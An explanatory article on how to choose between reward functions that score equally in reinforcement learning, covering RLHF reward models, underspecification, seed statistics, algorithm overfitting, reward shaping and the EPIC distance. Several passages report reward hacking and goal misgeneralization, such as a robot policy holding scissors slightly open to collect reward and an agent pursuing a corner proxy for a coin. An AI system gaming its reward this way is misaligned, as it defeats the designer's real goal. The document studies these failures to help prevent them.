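# How to choose between reward functions that perform equally well in training

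## What it means for two reward functions to tie

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated workshop or a conversation. A rule called the *reward function* turns what happened into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that the numbers tend to rise. Designers may write the reward function by hand, have a language model write it as code, or fit it to human judgements. With any of these methods, they can end up with several candidates that look equally good on every measurement from training, and then they have to choose on other grounds.

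### Rewards, policies and returns

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature (the *state*) and switches the heater on or off (the *action*). The reward is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the thermostat's way of choosing an action, for example "on below 70, off otherwise". It starts out more or less random and improves over many runs, or *episodes*. Training tries to make the *return* large, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

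$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but nobody has a line like that for "a helpful answer", so developers of language models often use a *reward model*, which is a reward function learned from data. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which of two outputs is better, and fit a reward model whose scores agree with those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

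Some of the machinery changes along the way. The action is now a whole response, one prompt and one response make up an episode, and there is usually no discounting. The policy also begins as a capable pretrained model, and developers do not want training to wreck it, so they subtract a penalty for drift:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

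In this expression, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ the reward model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. RLHF is now one of several stages in finishing a language model. Developers also train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right.

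### Reward and task score

A return measures how much reward a policy collected, not whether the policy did what its designer wanted. The thermostat's reward ignores how often the heater switches, so a policy that wears out the heater by switching it every few seconds could earn the same return as one that switches it less often. A designer who cares about the heater needs a second measure, separate from the reward, called the *task score* (or fitness in some papers).

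In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish the reward an agent learns from and the fitness used to measure its success. They simulated an agent in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and trained agents on each function for 75,000 steps. The obvious choice, a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward function also penalised thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. The size of the penalty mattered because agents rewarded too much for avoiding thirst did not eat often enough.

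So the reward that produces the best behaviour need not be a copy of what the designer cares about. It is whichever one leads the learner there. *Reward design problem* is the name for the search for it, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods in which language models write and revise reward code, gives it as a formula:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

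In the formula, the learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ uses a candidate reward $R$ to train a policy in environment $M$, and $F$ is that policy's task score. The best reward has the highest expected score among all the candidates $\mathcal{R}$. Because the score depends on the learning procedure, a reward can be best for one algorithm and mediocre for another. Singh and colleagues take the expectation over a distribution of environments, so two rewards can tie for the top score over a narrow set of environments but score differently over a wider one.

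Scores often separate the candidate reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a round in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated button-pressing task. The policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Choosing the best candidate was easy in that round, but it would have been harder if two had both reached 89%.

### Return, task score and preference accuracy

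"Equally good" can refer to any of three measurements, and they do not carry the same weight.

Equal *return* is the weakest evidence of a tie, because each policy's return is calculated with its own reward function and the scales are arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the return by ten but doesn't change which policies are best. If two policies trained on different reward functions both have a return of 40, we should assume the match is a coincidence of scale unless there is evidence otherwise.

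Reward models have a further looseness of this kind. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_2$ to response $y_1$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the fit, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Raw average scores from two reward models therefore cannot be compared directly. They addressed this by adding a small term in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

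Equal *task score* after training is much better evidence, since the same metric is applied to both policies. It is also the quantity used in the reward design problem. But it misses any difference that the metric doesn't measure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A gentler policy with the same score would have tied with it.

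Researchers usually measure reward models by *preference accuracy*, the share of held-out output pairs that a model ranks as the human judge did. Guessing gets 50%. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for a dialogue task that differed only in their random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix a model's starting weights and the order or sample of its data. Average accuracy was 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. By this measure the models were interchangeable, but they diverged when the researchers used them to select outputs and train language models.

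Two reward functions can tie in accuracy without tying in task score, and vice versa. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, researchers trained the same language model against 17 reward models. Those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the suite produced similarly good policies. Conversely, one reward model in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) ranked every pair correctly but gave different outputs very similar scores, and a language model trained on it did worse than language models trained on less accurate ones. Accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, while training also depends on the gap between them. A review of this literature in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also concludes that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee a well-behaved policy.

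### A room with a coin

A small example makes it possible to see a perfect tie from the inside. Take a room of five by five squares. The agent starts in one corner and can move one square up, down, left or right. In training, a coin always lies in the opposite corner. The designer wants the agent to fetch the coin, and has two candidate rewards:

- the *coin reward* pays 1 when the agent touches the coin;
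- the *corner reward* pays 1 when the agent enters the far corner.

Both pay 0 for everything else, and the episode ends when the agent collects its 1.

The shortest route across takes eight moves, and there are 70 such routes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an eight-move route earns $0.9^7$, or about 0.478, because the first move is not discounted. A ten-move route earns $0.9^9$, or about 0.387. These figures hold under either reward function because touching the coin and entering the corner are the same event in this room. The two functions give the same reward for every move the agent can make from every square it can reach, so under both, every policy has the same return and the 70 shortest routes are best.

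The two rewards also tie on the other measurements. A policy trained to perfection on either reward fetches the coin every time, so the task scores match. Both rewards assign the same ranking to any two walks through the room. If the designer runs the same deterministic training code from the same random seed, once with each reward, the two runs produce policies with identical weights. Further measurements in this room therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards.

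*Regret* is a convenient way to express how far a policy falls short. It is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy in question:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - V(\pi)$$

where $V$ is the expected return under some stated reward. By the coin reward, the ten-move route has a regret of about 0.091, and any shortest route has a regret of zero. An agent that cares only about the corner (loosely speaking) also has zero regret by the coin reward, for as long as the coin stays where it is.

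The definition comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which studies nearly the same situation, a mouse in a maze with cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to get the cheese, and the proxy goal is to go to the corner. The paper calls a maze *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training in such a maze does nothing to discourage a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. The coin room used in training is non-distinguishing in both directions, since every policy that is best for one goal is also best for the other.

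### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives this condition its general name. A training pipeline is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data of the kind it trained on. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other kinds of data.

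Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, the number of cases initially grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate (unrelated to the penalty above) and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with a four-day illness gives growth of 0.25 per day, and so does a rate of 0.35 with a ten-day illness. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 36% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

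They found the same pattern in large neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that were identical except for the random seed. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A classifier's rank on the ordinary images did not predict its rank on the pixelated ones.

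This spread distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data favor the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model on that data had to use it, and retraining would probably reproduce the fault. In an underspecified problem, a good solution fits the data as well as any other, and arbitrary details of training determine whether the pipeline returns it. The coin room is underspecified because the coin reward, which is correct, and its rival both fit the data perfectly.

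Policies can pass a complete check for identical behaviour and still differ. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several policies to imitate the same expert, then used formal verification to find policies that take the same action in every state they can reach. Some of these still differed in which inputs they relied on most. These differences had practical effects, because groups of such policies acting together could do better than single ones when the environment changed. The experiment held the training data fixed and did not compare reward functions, but the lesson still applies to them, since policies that behave identically in one environment may behave differently in another.

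### When a tie is harmless

Some ties do not matter. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bake a cake in a particular kitchen. If the robot will only ever work in that kitchen, and two rewards lead to the same behaviour there, it makes no difference which one the designer keeps. The tie in the coin room doesn't matter either if every future room has its coin in the far corner.

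A robot moved to another kitchen may have options that the first kitchen never offered, and two rewards that agreed about everything in the first kitchen can disagree about these new options. When a reward will be used in new environments, Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the candidates still under consideration to include the true reward itself, not just one that produces the same behaviour in the original environment.

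Reward models for language models are almost never used only on outputs like those they were tested on. Their accuracy is measured on a fixed collection of outputs that people have judged. Training then changes the language model, so its outputs drift away from that collection even if the prompts stay the same. A tie in preference accuracy therefore applies to outputs like those in the collection, and may not hold for the outputs the model produces later in training.

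When a tie might matter, it makes sense to start with the checks that could eliminate the problem. More training runs may show that the candidates don't perform equally well, and some algebra may show that they are the same reward written in two forms. If neither check resolves the tie, the designer can watch what the trained policies do, use each candidate to rank the same trajectories, and then look for environments in which the candidates disagree. Reward models need their own tests before anyone trains on them, followed by trial training against each and a comparison of the resulting policies. Arguments from simplicity and from pretraining come after the measurements and help with questions they leave open. The designer then has to commit to one candidate or find a way to keep several.

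## Checking that the tie is real

Two rewards can look tied only because the designer has not measured them well enough to tell them apart. Training is noisy, so a handful of runs can hide a large difference. The task score may have a ceiling that both rewards have reached, or the training algorithm may not have fully optimized one of them.

### Too few runs

Suppose a designer trains five policies on each of two rewards, with a different random seed for every run. Both sets average 80% success, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

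$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{5} + \frac{10^2}{5}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 standard errors, or roughly 15 points, in each direction. The observed difference is zero, but one reward could easily be 10 points better than the other. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 31 seeds for each reward.

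Only whole training runs count towards that number. Testing one trained policy on another thousand episodes gives a more precise score for that policy, but doesn't show how a policy trained from a different seed would have done.

A non-significant difference does not establish a tie either, since no difference will be significant in a small enough experiment. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and to accept the tie only if the whole interval lies inside that margin. With a margin of 5 points, five seeds per reward cannot establish a tie in this example, even when the averages are identical.

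Detecting a difference reliably takes even more seeds. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that they have the same spread. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it suggests about 100 seeds if the difference is half a standard deviation (5 points in the example), 20 if it is one (10 points), and 5 to 10 if it is two (20 points). With 31 seeds, a true difference of 5 points would reach significance only about half the time.

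*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives an example of a false tie. It compares two versions of a learning algorithm, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its parameters. With five seeds each, the difference was not significant. With ten, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the interval for the difference ran from 732 to 2,612. The experiment compared algorithms, not rewards, but seed noise affects both kinds of comparison in the same way.

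### Picking the winner from many candidates

Noise does more damage when the designer starts with many candidates and keeps the best. Take ten rewards that all have a true success rate of 80%, and train five policies on each. Each average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{5}$, or about 4.5 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score will be too high by

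$$1.54 \times 4.5 \approx 7 \text{ points}$$

The designer's winning reward scores about 87%, but its true score is 80%. This can create a false tie. Suppose a colleague has written a single reward by hand, and it scores 87% over five runs. The two rewards look equal, but only the colleague's score is an unbiased estimate, because the designer's reward was picked for scoring highest. The colleague's reward is therefore expected to be 7 points better. Automated methods make the problem worse. When a language model writes eight rewards in a round, as in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, each round has eight chances to produce a lucky high score.

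The remedy is to retrain with each finalist reward on new seeds and exclude the earlier runs from the comparison. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) separates the search from the comparison in this way. One stage searched over twelve parameters of a reward, once with an evolutionary algorithm and once at random with the same budget, and kept one reward from each search. A later stage compared those two rewards with simpler alternatives on two training tasks and one task that neither search had used.

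### Tests with no room left

Running more seeds does not help if the measure cannot detect a difference. Two policies that both succeed 100% of the time may perform very differently on a harder version of the task. This saturation is easy to spot at 100%, but it can also happen well below the top of a scale.

*RewardBench 2* reports a useful experiment with 17 reward models. The researchers used each one to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They scored the resulting policies on nine tasks, on which the starting model averaged 54.1. They also tried each reward model in best-of-16 sampling, where a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, with no training.

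| Reward models | Benchmark score | Score after PPO | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three that match but score poorly | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Five that do not match | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 | 49.2–56.4 |

A reward model "matches" here if it comes from the same family of base models as the policy and was trained on similar prompts. The levelling-off between benchmark scores of 49.8 and 68.5 holds only for the nine reward models in the first row. Two mismatched reward models also score in that range, but the policies trained on them did worse.

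The nine reward models may be equally good, or the test may be too insensitive to separate them. The test does detect some differences, since it picked out both the poor reward models and the mismatched ones. Among the nine, there is also no sign that policy scores follow benchmark scores. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score led to a policy score of 60.2, and the one with the highest led to 59.8.

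But two of the nine have the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and their policies still differ by 0.8 points. The whole group spans only 1.2 points, so this test could not detect a real difference of half a point. With best-of-16 sampling, the same nine span 5.8 points, and the two with matching settings differ by 0.6. The two tests use slightly different tasks, but the wider spread is fairly strong evidence that the nine reward models differ in how well they pick answers.

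The scoring may also hide differences between policies. Each policy's score comes from its best checkpoint across several training settings, so a policy that peaked early and then got worse could tie with one that stayed good. The plateau is also close to 60.3, the score of a model that the Tulu developers trained directly on the same preference data, without a separate reward model. The starting model and the data may therefore limit the score, in which case any decent reward model would have reached that limit.

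So the nine reward models tie at getting this language model to about 60 on these nine tasks, and a developer who needs only that can pick any of them. The experiment gives much less reason to expect a tie on other tasks, or in longer training with a weaker penalty for drift.

A test that leaves more room for scores to differ can help show whether a tie is real. When the researchers set up best-of-16 sampling, they first tried stronger language models to write the answers. Too many of the 16 answers were correct, which left the reward models little to choose between, so they went back to a weaker language model. One warning sign was that results on the different tasks stopped correlating with each other. In the benchmark itself, reward models have to find one good answer among four, not two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

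### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

A comparison with plenty of seeds and headroom can still mislead if it uses only one training algorithm. Designers usually find rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed groups that had published driving systems. All eight that described how they designed their reward had adjusted it by hand until their algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. This selects for rewards that suit that algorithm but may not suit others.

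Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call the result *overfitting* and define it by comparison with an alternative reward. Let $F(r, D)$ be the expected task score after training on reward $r$ in a set of learning conditions $D$, meaning algorithms, settings and environments. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to the conditions $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ exists such that

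$$F(r_1, D_1) > F(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{but} \quad F(r_1, D) < F(r_2, D)$$

where $D$ is a wider range of conditions.

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, with the same kind of four-number rewards and episodes of 200 steps. The task score is again the number of steps without hunger, here added up over all of training. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

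The rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.07 between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so they put only about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards in the same order. It was 0.11 between the rankings at learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers compared the rankings of 107 reward functions that people wrote under Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The PPO and A2C rankings agreed most, with a tau of 0.25. Four of the other five pairs had a tau slightly below zero. One reward function led to an average score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million.

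Some of this disagreement must be noise, since ten runs per reward is not many when the task score varies this much. Booth and colleagues picked that last reward because its gap was so large, then ran it 30 more times with each algorithm. The new averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap had shrunk by almost half, as one would expect after picking an extreme case. In another rerun, the reward that had come first out of 5,196 at a discount factor of 0.8 clearly lost over 1,000 runs to a reward chosen for a different discount factor. Still, 16 of the 18 such reruns confirmed the original winner, so noise does not explain all of the disagreement.

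Booth and colleagues also recruited 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, and gave each an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a bonus. Participants tried about four rewards on average. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on every reward each person had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with fixed settings. They counted a final choice as overfit if a reward the person had discarded scored over 20,000 higher with at least one algorithm. By that standard, 15 of 22 people (68%) had overfit. One had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted another that scored 1,031.

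The 68% is probably too high. If someone discarded three rewards, there were nine chances for one of them to score better, and the DDQN average above moved by more than 90,000 on a rerun, so luck alone could sometimes produce a gap of 20,000. A stricter measure in the paper's appendix, which averages over the three algorithms before comparing, gives 11 of 24, or 46%. The study does show that many people discarded a reward that would have worked better under other algorithm settings. It does not show that their final choices were better under the settings they had chosen, because neither measure uses those settings.

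### Repeating the comparison under other conditions

The practical check is to repeat the comparison with another algorithm, another discount factor and a longer training run. The reruns by Booth and colleagues include a near-tie that shows why. Both of these rewards went through 1,000 runs of Q-learning in each condition:

- the *plain reward* gives 0.5 when the agent is fed and −0.05 when it is hungry, whatever its thirst;
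- the *graded reward* gives 1 when the agent is fed and not thirsty, 0 when it is fed but thirsty, and −1 when it is hungry.

At a discount factor of 0.5, the plain reward averaged about 100,700 and the graded reward about 98,700, a difference of 2%. At 0.99, the plain reward still averaged 98,100, but the graded reward fell to 60,100. A designer who tested only at 0.5 would have had no reason to prefer either.

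The plain reward did well at all three discount factors, but when the researchers raised the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.25, its average fell to about 53,800 and a different reward did much better. It therefore makes sense to vary several settings, one at a time so that the cause of any change is clear. The same task score should be used for every run, because returns under different discount factors are not comparable.

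Training length matters because a reward can be slow to learn from and still lead to a good policy. Totals like those above, which add up the task score over all of training, favour rewards that are quick to learn from. Two candidates with different totals may end up with equally good policies, and two that tie after a short run may differ after a longer one. A reward model that gives similar scores to most outputs can also slow learning. Plotting the task score against training time for each candidate shows whether either policy is still improving.

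If the tie survives these changes, more runs of the same kind are unlikely to break it. If the tie breaks, the candidate that performs well across conditions is usually the safer choice, but the original tie still stands for a designer who will only ever use one algorithm with one set of settings. These checks are practical for small problems. Booth and colleagues' neural-network agents took 3 to 11 minutes each to train, so 31 seeds for each of two rewards would take between 3 and 11 hours per condition on one machine. For a large language model, even a second run may be too expensive, and the designer then has to admit that the tie is unconfirmed.

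### Failed training and wrong rewards

A policy can score poorly on the task because the algorithm never found the behaviour that the reward function favours, or because it found that behaviour but the reward function favours the wrong thing. Two reward functions can therefore tie with low task scores for different reasons.

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models write rewards that teach a policy nothing or teach it the wrong thing. They tested two automated methods, Eureka and URDP, on 20 simulated tasks for robot hands. Both methods revise rewards in light of training results. With 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's, the return and the success rate both stayed near zero throughout training, which they call *optimization collapse*. With 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's, the policy earned a high return but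 failed the task, which is reward hacking. Optimization collapse was therefore at least twice as common as reward hacking for both methods.

In one of their examples, where two hands lift a pot, the reward included the pot's speed at each instant, which was so noisy that the policy learned nothing. In another, where the hands open a pair of scissors, the reward gave credit for how open the scissors were, and the policy collected it by holding them slightly open without finishing the job. More training or a different algorithm might make the first reward work, but would probably just make the second policy better at holding the scissors slightly open.

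However, a flat return does not prove that the reward is at fault. The reward that scored 107 with A2C would have looked like optimization collapse to anyone who had not also tried it with DDQN.

In a small environment, the designer can remove the doubt by computing the best policy directly, without any learning. Booth and colleagues did this for the reward functions that their 30 participants submitted. The best policy solved the task for 25 of them when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant had given a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, which no change of algorithm can fix.

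For larger tasks, the designer can use a rougher test, which is to take a trajectory that does the task well, from a human demonstration or the rival candidate's policy, and calculate its return under the suspect reward. If the good trajectory has a higher return than the trained policy, the algorithm has not finished optimising. If it has a lower return, the reward favours the worse behaviour.

The same test works on a tie at 80%. Suppose the policy trained on reward A averages 40 under reward A, while the policy trained on reward B averages 50 under reward A. Training on A has then missed a higher-scoring policy, and the designer should train on A for longer, or with another algorithm, before calling the two rewards equal.

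## Checking whether the candidates are the same reward in another form

Two candidates that stay tied through more seeds, other algorithms and longer training may be the same reward written in two ways. If so, any policy that beats another under one reward also beats it under the other, and watching the trained policies will never tell the rewards apart. Designers can often check for this with some algebra before running more training.

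### Changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies intact. A less obvious change with the same property is *potential-based shaping*. Designers often add a bonus to guide learning, and the bonus can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that never does. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in potential at each step:

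$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, and $s'$ is the state after it. The proof is short. Over the first $T$ steps of an episode, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the task never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. If it does end, the designer gives the final state a potential of zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the episode started and not on anything the policy did.

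Ng and colleagues also proved that any added bonus that doesn't have this form will change the best policies for some reward in some environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of course slides on that paper, gives the example of an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent received a bonus for progress towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. A potential that rises as the goal gets closer would have penalized it for moving away.

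A robot that moves between a hall and a kitchen makes a convenient test case. At each step it presses a button for one of the two rooms and ends up there, and $\gamma$ is 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy. There are three candidate rewards:

- the *kitchen reward* pays 4 for every step that ends in the kitchen and 0 otherwise;
- the *shaped reward* pays 4 for every step that starts in the kitchen and −4 for every step that starts in the hall;
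- the *entry reward* pays 4 for a step from the hall to the kitchen and 0 otherwise.

The shaped reward is the kitchen reward with a potential of 8 for the hall and 0 for the kitchen. For example, a step from the hall to the kitchen has a shaped reward of $4 + 0.5 \times 0 - 8 = -4$. The entry reward is a different reward, but it could easily tie with the kitchen reward in training. If every training episode starts in the hall and ends when the robot reaches the kitchen, the two rewards are equal for every move. If the robot keeps going after it reaches the kitchen, the best policy under the kitchen reward stays there and has a return of 8. The best policy under the entry reward walks out and back in forever, like the bicycle, and its return under the kitchen reward is only 5.33.

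Reward models for language models have their own version of shaping. If $f$ is any function of the prompt, then

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

fits human preferences exactly as well as $r$ does, as Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, includes a proof that $r$ and $r'$ also share the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The extra term adds the same amount whatever the policy writes, so it can't favour one response over another.

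Rescaling matters more in this setting because doubling $r$ while keeping $\beta$ fixed has the same effect as halving the penalty for drift. Two reward models that differ only in scale will therefore produce different policies unless the developer adjusts $\beta$ to match. To check for equivalence, a developer can score several responses to each prompt with both models and subtract each model's average for that prompt. If one set of centred scores is a positive constant multiple of the other, the two models are equivalent on those responses, and the multiple gives the correction to $\beta$.

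### What unlimited data would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how far more demonstrations or comparisons can narrow the choice of reward. For each kind of data, they asked which changes to the reward would leave even an unlimited supply of that data exactly the same.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
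|---|---|
| The best policy, showing every best action in every state | Everything except which actions are best |
| A policy that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, by a known formula | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the reward for transitions the agent can never reach |
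| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Only the reward for impossible transitions |
| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | Scale and impossible transitions, and in some environments much more |

In these results, noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so the error rate shows how close two options are. If judges prefer one trajectory 75% of the time, its return must be higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A judge who never errs reveals only the order. The order alone doesn't determine whether an even chance of the best and worst outcomes is better than a guaranteed middling one, so noise-free comparisons may not identify the best policy when the environment is random.

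Two reward functions can also differ only in how they divide an action's reward among its possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 10 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y has the same average as a reward of 5 for reaching either, so the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues call such a change *S′-redistribution*. It also includes any change to the rewards for impossible transitions, because those rewards never enter an average.

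Most of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because the remaining possible rewards share the same best policies. When two learned rewards differ only in ways the data leave open, collecting more data of the same kind won't distinguish them, but data from a second environment might. Real data will usually leave more ambiguity than the table suggests, because they are finite and people's mistakes don't follow a formula.

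### Measuring the difference with EPIC

When the rewards are neural networks or long programs, nobody can see the shaping by looking. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping and scale and requires no policy training. The first step is to remove the shaping from each reward:

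$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \bar{R}(s') - \bar{R}(s) - \gamma \bar{R}$$

Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average reward for a step from $s$ when the action and the next state are random and independent of each other, and $\bar{R}$ is the average of $\bar{R}(s)$ over random starting states. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and $\bar{R}(s)$ by the same amount, so the change cancels when the formula subtracts $\bar{R}(s)$. The term for $s'$ cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes any constant.

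The second step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting sets of numbers over a sample of transitions, and turn it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent on the sample, 1 means they are exact opposites, and uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71.

The two-room robot has only four possible steps, so the calculation fits on paper. For the shaped reward, the average reward is −4 for steps from the hall, 4 for steps from the kitchen and 0 overall. The step from the hall to the kitchen therefore becomes

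$$-4 + 0.5 \times 4 - (-4) - 0.5 \times 0 = 2$$

For the entry reward the three averages are 2, 0 and 1, and the same step becomes $4 + 0.5 \times 0 - 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. This table gives each reward before and after the removal of shaping:

| Step | Kitchen reward | Shaped reward | Entry reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 → −2 | −4 → −2 | 0 → −1.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 4 → 2 | −4 → 2 | 4 → 1.5 |
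| Kitchen to hall | 0 → −2 | 4 → −2 | 0 → 0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 0 → −0.5 |

The kitchen and shaped rewards are now identical, so $\rho = 1$ and the distance is 0. For the kitchen and entry rewards, the products of the paired numbers add up to $3 + 3 - 1 - 1 = 4$, and the squares add up to 16 and 5. This gives

$$\rho = \frac{4}{\sqrt{16 \times 5}} \approx 0.45, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.45}{2}} \approx 0.53$$

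Correlating the original numbers would have given the wrong answer. The kitchen reward has a correlation of 0 with the shaped reward, even though the two are equivalent, and a correlation of 0.58 with the entry reward, which is not equivalent to it.

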